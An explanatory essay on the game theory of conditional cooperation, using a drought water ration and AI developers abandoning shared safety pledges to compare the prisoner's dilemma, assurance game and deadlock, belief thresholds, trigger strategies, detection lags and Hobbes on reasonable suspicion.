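# Conditional cooperation when rivals are expected to abandon shared safety commitments

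## Mutual restraint and the games that describe it

A mutual restraint is a limit that each of several parties accepts on the understanding that the others accept it too. Examples include water rations, fishing quotas, arms treaties and many of the safety pledges that technology companies make. Each party's willingness to keep such a limit depends at least partly on the others keeping it, but no party can observe in advance what the others will do. Breaking or abandoning the restraint is *defection*. A party may defect because it expects others to, before they have done so, and this is *pre-emptive* defection. A *conditional cooperator* is a party that keeps the restraint if enough others do, or if it expects them to.

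Suppose a town in a drought allows each home a fixed amount of water a day. One household has kept to its ration so far, but now expects its neighbours to overdraw at the weekend to fill their tanks before the reservoir falls further. Should it fill its own tank first?

An AI developer can be in a similar position. It and its main rival have both promised not to release any new model until it has passed a two-month set of safety tests. The developer comes to believe that the rival will skip the tests for its next release, and that customers will go to whichever company ships first.

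Real companies have reasoned along these lines. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported its argument that the world could end up less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would adopt similar promises, but this one was its own, so a rival that had made no such promise was not breaking a shared commitment. By the end of November, however, the company was slowing down. Eadicicco (2026),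 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January.

The household and the developer each face three questions that are easily confused: whether defecting is in their interest, whether morality permits it, and whether they have good grounds for expecting the others to defect. A household might gain from overdrawing and still wrong its neighbours. It might be entitled to match neighbours who really do cheat, yet have only a rumour that they do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also separates interest from morality when it discusses nations competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning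 AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On a cosmopolitan view of morality, whether a nation ought to race depends on whether its victory would be much better for the world, not on whether racing serves the nation. Anthropic appealed to both morality and interest in its February argument, citing the world's safety and its own ability to compete.

### Observed, expected and threatened defection

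People say "the others are defecting" in three different situations. In the first, the others have already defected. For example, a neighbour's meter shows excess use, or a rival is selling an untested model. This is a claim about the past that someone can check. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic's revised policy contains a condition of this type, under which the company would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

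A prediction that others will defect can be wrong, and acting on it can make it come true. For example, a neighbour who sees the household filling its tank on Friday has a new reason to fill his own on Saturday.

A threat to defect is different from a forecast of defection. Suppose the neighbours say, "If you overdraw, so will we." On its face, that gives the household a reason to keep to the ration, since the neighbours would defect only if the household did so first. The neighbours have announced a trigger strategy, a plan to keep the restraint until someone defects and then to defect in return. A household that treats the threat as a forecast and overdraws first does the opposite of what the threat gives it reason to do. If the neighbours had instead said that they would overdraw whatever anyone else did, the household would have strong evidence for a forecast, but no threat. Threats are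 also risky, because neighbours who have promised to retaliate may do so over a misread meter.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory can describe exactly how one party's choice bears on another's. A game consists of the parties, the choices open to each, and a *payoff* to each party for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how good the outcome is by that party's own standards. In the simplest games only the order of the numbers matters, so 3 is better than 2 but not by any particular amount. The standards need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind can all end up less successful than if they had not pursued them rationally.

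A party's *best reply* is the choice that earns it the highest payoff, given what the other party does. A choice is a *dominant strategy* if it is the best reply to everything the other party might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. It is stable in that sense, but it can still be bad for every party.

The three games that matter most for mutual restraint each have two parties, and each party can keep the restraint or defect. In the drought example, the two parties are the household and a single neighbour, which simplifies the situation by leaving out the effect of large numbers. The first number in each cell is the household's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

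### The prisoner's dilemma

| | Neighbour keeps | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Household defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the neighbour keeps to the ration, the household gets 2 by keeping to it and 3 by overdrawing. If the neighbour overdraws, the household gets 0 by keeping to the ration and 1 by overdrawing. Overdrawing is therefore the dominant strategy for both, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by keeping to the ration.

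The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for confessing requires each prisoner to know only his own payoffs, so he doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

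During a drought in a large town, watering one garden often makes no visible difference to the reservoir and benefits the garden whatever the neighbours do, yet every household would rather live in a town that keeps to the water ration than in one that does not. Many people describe the competition between AI developers in the same terms. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategic scenarios related to AI safety, matches races for greater capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to a different game. The developer with the two-month tests is hard to place in this scheme because it loses ground in the race by adopting the safe practice.

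### The assurance game

| | Neighbour keeps | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Household defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The household now does better by keeping the ration if its neighbour keeps it, but it still does better by breaking the ration if the neighbour does. Neither choice is dominant. The game has two equilibria, one in which both keep the ration and one in which both break it, and both parties prefer the first.

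The traditional illustration is a stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives a version in which hunters surround a stag, and all of them will eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a passing rabbit, he eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to the rabbit, so he chases the rabbit only if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

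Two households sharing a well may be in this position. If both keep to the ration, the well lasts until the rains, which each prefers to having a green lawn. If one pumps freely, the well fails, and the household that kept to the ration is worst off because it stored nothing. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how changes that reorder the outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma over a commons into a stag hunt. A fine for overdrawing would do this if it were large enough to make cheating on a compliant neighbour worse than complying.

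Several writers also place the race to build very powerful AI here. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use one model of a race between states that can produce either game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected reward for moving first exceeds the shared harm from a dangerous system, and a game with two equilibria if the harm is larger.

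The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game is easy to misjudge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They then argue that mutual racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, which lowers its value to 1, and that even a lone racer may not gain a decisive advantage, which lowers the value of racing alone to 3. Racing alone is now tied with mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true of strict dominance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies a game with such a tie as a weak prisoner's dilemma, because defection is still never worse than restraint and is better if the other side defects. In an assurance game, mutual restraint must be worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum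 also claim that cooperation brings substantial benefits of its own. Even a small benefit would break the tie, so the case for an assurance game rests on those benefits rather than on the risks of racing.

### Deadlock

| | Neighbour keeps | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Household defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant, but both parties prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint, so they have no shared interest in the limit. Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas*, which uses the same payoffs, gives the example of two countries that fail to reach an arms control agreement because neither wants to disarm. Two households would be in deadlock if both thought the ration was pointless, and two developers would be if both preferred selling untested models to having everyone wait.

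Deadlock gets little attention because its outcome is unsurprising, so analysts may overlook it. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye drew from Wagner a working rule that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. The rule applies to safety pledges. A company may sign one because signing takes little effort and refusing looks bad, so its signature is weak evidence that it wants the restraint.

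Whether rivals share an interest in restraint also depends on the period the payoffs cover. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock. Two unsafe players get 2 each, and two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, players in a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 each, while those in a pair that always plays unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to play safe. Two developers who look only at the next product cycle could therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that they have no common interest in restraint.

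The payoffs in a deadlock also leave out everyone outside the game. If two companies both prefer to skip their tests while the public bears most of the risk, the public still has grounds to object, even though the companies face no dilemma between themselves.

### "They will defect, so I may"

In all three games, defection is the best reply to defection. It is therefore reasonable in each of them to fear being the only one still keeping the limit, so this fear is not evidence of which game the parties are in. The games differ in how a party would act, and what it would want, if it had no reason for that fear.

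In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, expecting others to defect adds nothing to the self-interested case for defecting. The household that says "they will overdraw, so I may" would gain by overdrawing even if its neighbours held back. The expectation might still matter morally, since it can seem unfair to bear a burden that everyone else has abandoned, but that is an argument about fairness and needs defending as one. When the same parties meet repeatedly, expectations have some bearing on self-interest too, because restraint today may encourage restraint tomorrow. In deadlock, the expectation again adds nothing to the self-interested case, because the speaker did not want mutual restraint in the first place.

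In the assurance game, a household with the same payoffs should keep the ration if it is confident that its neighbour will keep it, and break it if it is confident that its neighbour will not. How much confidence it needs depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. A mistaken expectation is also far more harmful here, because it can destroy an arrangement that both parties wanted and that would have held. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a nation which races because it thinks its rival is bound to race may cause the rival to start.

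In some situations, expecting a rival to defect is a reason to cooperate. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. A driver who is sure that the other won't swerve should therefore swerve. Similarly, if one household's overdrawing would strain the shared well but two households' overdrawing would ruin it permanently, a household that expects its neighbour to overdraw has a self-interested reason to keep to its ration.

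Two questions help distinguish the three main games. The first is whether a party would keep the limit if it were certain that the other would. It would in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. The second is whether it would accept an enforceable rule that bound both parties. It would in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a deadlock. A company's statements are weak evidence of which game it is in, because a company in any of the three has reason to say "We would stop if they would," which sounds better than the alternatives. Lotz reported that OpenAI had echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails. If both companies mean it, they are not in a deadlock, but a sincere call for binding rules fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as an assurance game.

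The parties may have different preferences. Suppose that a careful developer would gladly run its tests if its rival did, while the rival would skip them in any event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game of this shape a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. The rival defects because defection is its dominant strategy, the careful developer defects because it knows this, and both finish worse off than if both had tested. The careful developer's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do, and that expectation rests entirely on a judgement of what the rival wants. If that judgement is wrong, and the rival would also have tested if the careful developer did, then two conditional cooperators give up a mutual restraint that both preferred.

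## When expected defection makes defection the best reply

A household in an assurance game is rarely sure what its neighbour will do, so it needs to know how likely the neighbour must be to show restraint before it is better off doing the same. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Neighbour keeps | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Household defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

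Let p be the probability that the neighbour keeps to the ration. Keeping to it gives the household 4 if the neighbour does too and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Overdrawing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Keeping to the ration is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. This is the household's *belief threshold*, the lowest probability of the neighbour's restraint at which its own restraint is still a best reply. A household that puts the probability at 60 per cent thinks its neighbour will probably comply, but it should still overdraw, because overdrawing is worth 2.6 and keeping to the ration is worth only 2.4.

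The threshold depends on the loss from being the only party to keep the limit, which is 2 here (2 − 0), and the gain from matching the neighbour's restraint, which is 1 (4 − 3). It equals the loss divided by the sum of the two, or 2/3. If the town delivered emergency water to households that had kept to the ration while others overdrew, and this raised the payoff for lone restraint from 0 to 1.5, the loss would shrink to 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 1/3. The household would then need less trust in the neighbour to keep to the ration, even though he would be no more trustworthy than before.

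### Risk dominance

If the household doesn't know what its neighbour will do and treats both choices as equally likely, keeping to the ration is worth 2 and overdrawing is worth 2.5. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the *risk-dominant* choice as roughly the best response to that belief. In a symmetric two-party game, restraint is risk-dominant if its belief threshold is below one half. Here the threshold is 2/3, so overdrawing is risk-dominant even though both households prefer the outcome where neither overdraws.

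*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) uses an equivalent test, which multiplies together what each party would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A household that departs alone from mutual restraint loses 1, so the product for the two households is 1. A household that departs alone from mutual overdrawing loses 2, so the product is 4. Mutual overdrawing is therefore risk-dominant.

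Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show why the better equilibrium may not be the obvious choice. If you take the bet, you win $10,000 when another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 when that person declines. Both of you do best if both accept, but you can expect to gain from accepting only if you think the other person is more than 90 per cent likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

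Theorists disagree about whether risk dominance should decide between equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the concept but ranked it below *payoff dominance*, the principle that rational players will choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them. According to van Damme and Carlsson, Harsanyi and Selten knew that this ranking was hard to justify.

The main argument on the other side comes from Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Suppose each party sees the payoffs with a slight error, and that in some of the games they might be in, defection is best whatever the other does. A party whose estimate falls just outside that region has to allow that the other's estimate may fall inside it, so it defects too. A party whose estimate is slightly more favourable to restraint then has to allow for that defection, and so on. Similar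 reasoning runs the other way from games in which restraint is always best. As the errors shrink towards zero, the two chains of reasoning meet at the point where risk dominance switches from one choice to the other. The parties therefore make the risk-dominant choice even when both can see, almost perfectly, that they are in an assurance game.

That result covers games with two parties and two choices. Cooperation can be more fragile in larger groups. Suppose that ten households share the well, with the same payoffs, and that one household's overdrawing is enough to make it fail. Keeping to the ration is then a household's best reply only if the probability that all nine others do so is at least 2/3. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 96 per cent likely to keep to the ration.

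### How fear feeds itself

The neighbour reasons the same way about the household. If he doubts the household, he is more likely to overdraw, which gives the household more reason to doubt him. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such doubts could grow through a "multiplier" effect until two rational parties with no other reason to attack each other did so.

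In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling points out that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint assets are in the same game.

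His first model gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for attacking by surprise, −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack and 0 if both attacked. He then added a fixed probability that each side would attack when it should not, through irrationality or accident, and assumed that both sides knew these probabilities. If each probability was 20 per cent, both sides still did best to hold back. If either was above 50 per cent, both attacked. No intermediate outcome was possible. If both sides can see that the basic probabilities alone give neither enough reason to attack, they can also see that neither needs to fear an attack prompted by the other's fear. The 50 per cent limit is a belief threshold, stated as the highest chance of attack that a party can tolerate.

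Fears do compound in other conditions that Schelling considered. One is nervousness. A frightened man becomes more likely to shoot without deciding to, and his visible fright alarms the burglar. Another is an unreliable warning system. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will rationally demand less evidence before it "retaliates". That makes an accidental attack by its own forces more likely, so the other government lowers its standard of evidence too.

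Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found another route to defection that requires neither nervousness nor false alarms. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's, and the cost can include anything the leader cares about, such as money diverted from fighting poverty. A few governments, the committed defectors, have costs so low that they would arm whatever the other did. The rest would prefer that neither side armed, but would arm if they were sure the other would.

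An example with invented numbers shows how restraint breaks down. Suppose that a government loses 10 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.4 if it alone arms, and that the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 is a committed defector, and the chance of facing one is 5 per cent. A 5 per cent risk of losing 10 leads any government with a cost below 0.88 to arm as well, which raises the share that will arm to 11 per cent. At an 11 per cent risk, governments with costs up to about 1.46 also arm, which raises the share to 18 per cent. The share then climbs to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and at the next step everyone arms. Both governments therefore arm even though, in about nine out of ten pairs, neither is a committed defector.

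Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is certain, however rare the committed defectors are, if the costs of arming satisfy what they call the multiplier condition. The condition holds if, for every possible cost, the share of governments with that cost or less, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, is at least as large as the cost itself.

The condition is hard to meet, because at every step there must be enough governments that are only slightly more reluctant than those already drawn in. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments were committed defectors and all the others had costs between 6 and 8. A 5 per cent risk would then lead none of the others to arm, since even the least reluctant would do so only if it thought its rival was more than 58 per cent likely to arm. The contagion also cannot occur if both sides know one side's preferences. A developer therefore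 cannot show that skipping its own tests is the best reply just by saying that its rival might be reckless. It must also be quite uncertain how much an ordinary rival would dislike skipping them.

### What talk can repair

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can work even when no one can enforce a promise and lying carries no penalty. They accept Robert Aumann's argument that communication is especially difficult in a stag hunt in which each party wants the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. In that situation, a government that intends to arm has as much reason to say "we will not arm" as one that does not intend to.

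In their solution, each government announces itself as a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. Ordinary governments say "dove" and mean it. Governments that are very keen to arm, including the committed defectors, also say "dove", because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Those in between, who are fairly willing to arm but care most about matching the other side, say "hawk". When two hawks meet, each recognises the other as this intermediate kind and both hold back. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. When two doves meet, the ordinary ones hold back and the very keen ones arm.

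This prevents the unravelling because the intermediate governments, through which fear would have spread to the others, have identified themselves. An ordinary government that hears "dove" is facing either another ordinary government or one that is very keen to arm. If the very keen ones are rare enough, its best reply is to take the risk of not arming. The probability of an arms race then falls from one to nearly zero.

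Even with talk, committed defectors sometimes exploit ordinary governments, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no amount of talk can prevent this without making the arms race certain again. The same messages can also support a much worse equilibrium, in which mutual restraint occurs only about half the time. Talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, and it does not help if the advantage of striking first is large enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Their historical examples are mixed. Britain proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913, and Germany's hawkish response set off a battleship race. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it. Both sides may have been sincere about the test ban treaty of 1963.

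### Trigger strategies

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defection is the best reply whatever the parties say or expect of each other. Repetition changes this because each party can make its future restraint depend on what the other has done. Norman and Trachtman use a repeated prisoner's dilemma among many states to explain how customary international law can affect behaviour without a world government to enforce it. The conditions that matter in their model include how patient the states are, how often and for how long they expect to deal with one another, and how much they know about who has complied.

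In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the payoff for defecting against a party that keeps the restraint, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual defection and S for keeping the restraint alone, with T > R > P > S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, uses this notation. For example, the payoffs could be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

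The parties also have a *discount factor*, δ, the weight they give to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A discount factor of 0.9 could mean that they value next month's water at 90 per cent of this month's, or that there is a 10 per cent chance each month of the arrangement ending for outside reasons.

Suppose that the neighbour follows *grim trigger*, the harshest trigger strategy, and answers a single defection by overdrawing for ever. If the household always keeps to the ration, it gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it overdraws, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good if

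3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

and this holds when δ is at least 1/2. For any payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is the one-round gain from defecting divided by the difference between exploiting the other party and suffering mutual defection. The neighbour's threat is credible because, once each expects the other to overdraw, overdrawing is the best reply for both.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the condition holds comfortably. The table gives the household's total payoff over the relationship if each party either follows grim trigger or always overdraws.

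| | Neighbour follows grim trigger | Neighbour always overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Household follows grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Household always overdraws** | 14 | 10 |

With these payoffs, repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the best reply to conditional restraint. The household loses only 1 by trusting a neighbour who always overdraws, since it can stop after one round, and gains 16 by trusting one who reciprocates. It should therefore keep to the ration if there is at least a 1 in 17 chance (about 6 per cent) that the neighbour is a conditional cooperator.

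A trigger strategy therefore does not justify defecting first. It deters only if the household waits until it has observed a defection, because a neighbour who expects the household to overdraw next week whatever he does gains nothing by restraining himself this week. A household that overdraws on a forecast has abandoned the trigger strategy and is making a separate bet, which is a poor one at these payoffs. Overdrawing first gains the household 1 if the forecast is right and loses it 16 if the forecast is wrong. It would have to be more than 94 per cent sure that its neighbour was about to overdraw, and would go on overdrawing, for the bet to be worth making. This threshold considers only self-interest, and contract and treaty law have their own tests for a breach that has not yet happened.

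The experiments suggest that people respond to this kind of risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, 56 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16 per cent did when it was not. Even when cooperation was risk-dominant, it remained low in some treatments and reached high levels only when participants needed very little confidence in each other. That a trigger strategy could sustain restraint is therefore a weak reason to predict that it will. Communication may also matter. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a different critical discount factor for parties who can communicate before choosing their strategies, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

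### Detection lags

In the example so far, the neighbour discovers overdrawing after one round. But meters may be read only twice a year, and a rival may not learn for many months that a developer has skipped its safety tests. In a *GT-HarmBench* scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister's worst case is that his country accepts limits while its rival "quietly" accelerates.

Let the detection lag L be the number of rounds in which a defector collects T before the other party responds. The case above is L = 1. With a longer lag, the household that overdraws gets 5 for L rounds and 1 in every round after that. Grim trigger now deters it only if

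δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, the right-hand side is still 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the parties can sustain restraint with a lag of six rounds but not seven. Keeping to the ration forever is worth 30, while overdrawing is worth 28.7 if the neighbour takes six rounds to respond and 30.9 if he takes seven. More patient parties could tolerate a longer lag, up to 68 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99.

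As the lag grows, restraint becomes precarious well before it becomes impossible. The belief thresholds show that a longer lag raises both what the household can gain by cheating a neighbour who reciprocates and what it can lose to a neighbour who cheats.

| Detection lag in rounds | Value of overdrawing against grim trigger (keeping is worth 30) | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 6% |
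| 3 | 20.8 | 23% |
| 5 | 26.4 | 53% |
| 6 | 28.7 | 79% |
| 7 | 30.9 | none: overdrawing is always better |

With a lag of one round, overdrawing first is worthwhile only if the household is almost certain that its neighbour will always overdraw, but with a lag of six, a 22 per cent chance is enough. The parties' characters and payoffs per round are the same in both cases. Two developers who find it hard to trust each other might therefore gain more from prompt independent checks on whether each has completed its tests than from new assurances of good intent.

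### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger is dangerous if the parties can misread each other. Suppose that in each round there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty meter falsely shows overdrawing, and that both households see the reading and act on it. Under grim trigger, one false reading ends the restraint for good. The chance of a false reading within 20 rounds is 64 per cent, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the value of the arrangement to each household falls from 30 to 23.8.

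Under a more forgiving plan, households punish defection for a limited time and then return to restraint. The defector must still lose more from the punishment than it gained. A household gains an extra 2 by overdrawing once, and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection compared with mutual restraint. One round of punishment is too little, because the loss comes a round later and so counts for only 1.8. Two rounds are enough, because the losses count for 3.4. With the same faulty meter, two-round punishment is worth 28.4 to each household. This avoids most of the damage from false alarms while still leaving a household worse off if it cheats.

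*Tit for tat* starts with restraint and then copies the other party's last move, so it forgives a defection once the other party returns to restraint. It works badly when only one party wrongly believes the other has defected. If the household mistakenly thinks its neighbour overdrew, it overdraws in the next round, he copies it in the round after, and they keep taking turns. Each then alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. To end the cycle, one of them has to let a defection pass.

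The more slowly a party detects violations, the less lenient it can be about them. If the household can overdraw for three rounds before its neighbour responds, the shortest punishment that deters overdrawing rises from two rounds to five. A longer punishment also does more harm if the neighbour was mistaken about the violation.

### A known last round

A trigger strategy works only if defection can be punished later. If both households know that the ration ends after the tenth week, neither has a reason to hold back in that week, since the other cannot respond afterwards. Both will therefore overdraw in the tenth week whatever happens in the ninth, so restraint in the ninth week earns no reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so in theory neither household ever holds back.

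Real behaviour is less extreme. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people often cooperate early in games with a known end and stop near the last round. Several experiments found less cooperation in these games than in games of the same expected length with an uncertain end, but a public goods experiment did not find this difference. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simulated race between AI companies that avoids a known end by hiding the number of rounds from the players.

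The argument depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so a known end need not undo it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a shared belief that the end is near can undermine restraint as much as a contractual end date can. If two developers both believed the next release would be the last one that mattered, they would have little reason to care about their reputations after it.

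### When one defection wins for good

Punishment also fails if the defection removes the other party's ability to punish. Suppose overdrawing once, before the neighbour can respond, gives the household a probability w of taking permanent control of the well. If the household succeeds, it gets 5 in every later round and the neighbour gets nothing. If it fails, the neighbour carries out his grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.9, overdrawing is worth 14 + 36w and restraint is worth 30, so the household does better by overdrawing if w exceeds 44 per cent.

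Patience hardly helps, because a patient party also values a permanent victory more. At a discount factor of 0.99 the limit rises to 49 per cent, and no discount factor can raise it above 50 per cent. If victory is certain, overdrawing is dominant however much the parties care about the future. The self-interested case for moving first is strongest here, because a party that waits to observe a defection will see it too late.

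That case rests on two assumptions. One is that a single defection would be decisive, which a winner-take-all prize doesn't guarantee. In the simulated race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the final prize goes to the leader, and a company advances 1.5 steps in an unsafe round and 1 step in a safe one. A company that falls behind after a rival's single unsafe round can still catch up if rounds remain, although it may have to develop unsafely to do so.

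The other assumption is that winning would be better than mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines this for two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, the leading country does best to match its rival's pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. The catastrophe must be worse if racing while the rival pauses would greatly improve the leader's chance of winning, if coming second would be very bad for the leader, or if the leader thinks racing is fairly safe. Two governments with the same technology could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about the danger.

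Schelling considered what two sides can do when each values victory more than peace. If a surprise attack always succeeds, attacking is the dominant strategy for both. But suppose victory is worth 1.5, peace is worth 1, and a surprise attack succeeds only half the time. Attacking a side that is holding back is then worth 0.75 on average, and each side has reason to hold back if the chance of an irrational or accidental attack by the other is below 25 per cent. Each side may therefore benefit from making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed, even at its own expense. Schelling compares them to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business together.

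## How much evidence of coming defection justifies withdrawing first

In the example with a belief threshold of 2/3, the household did better by overdrawing even if it thought its neighbour was 60 per cent likely to comply. But if it had promised him that it would keep to the ration, overdrawing would break that promise even though he would probably keep his.

### Hobbes on reasonable suspicion

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a classic defence of withdrawing first in *Leviathan*. He discusses covenants, which are agreements that at least one party is trusted to carry out later. If neither party has acted yet and no power can compel them, Hobbes holds that the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". He thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, so whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow. Where a government can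 enforce the covenant, the fear that the other party won't follow is no longer reasonable, and the party due to act first must do so.

Hobbes holds that moral rules always require a sincere desire for peace but do not always require action, because someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". But someone who has sufficient security that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war. A household therefore cannot use Hobbes to justify withdrawing first just because it would like more certainty.

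Hobbes also restricts which suspicions count. The cause of the fear must arise after the covenant, as "some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform". A danger that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Hobbes uses this reasoning against people who thought they need not keep faith with heretics or habitual promise-breakers. So if the household knew when it agreed to the ration that its neighbour had overdrawn in the last drought, that history cannot release it now, but seeing him install a second pump might.

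Hobbes's restriction that only fear arising from a new fact can void a covenant is hard to square with the rest of his argument. Where nobody can enforce promises, people have reason to fear each other from the start, and Hobbes concludes that mutual promises made in those conditions "are no covenants" at all. If he is right, there is no valid promise for a new fact to cancel. One way to reconcile the two claims is to apply the restriction only to covenants that both sides had adequate reason to trust when they made them. For mutual restraint, the restriction is a better guide than the claim that the original fear voids the promise, because someone who promises in full knowledge of a risk has promised very little if that same risk releases him. But a fact that one side concealed is new to the other when it comes out, and fresh evidence can turn a slight suspicion into a strong one.

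### The reply to the Foole

Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who claims that it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes's reply covers cases in which the other party has already performed or some power will make him perform, and does not address people who are afraid to perform first.

Hobbes gives two reasons why breaking the covenant is unreasonable in those cases. First, we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a cheat who profits by luck has still chosen badly. Second, nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world, and a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, which he cannot count on.

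The argument about groups is weaker if cheating is hard to detect, since a household whose meter nobody reads can overdraw without anyone learning that it cheats. The Foole also has in mind prizes, such as a kingdom, so large that the winner no longer has to fear anyone. Hobbes answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that his success would teach others to rebel against him. This answer depends on the odds, so it would fail for a defection that was very likely to win permanently.

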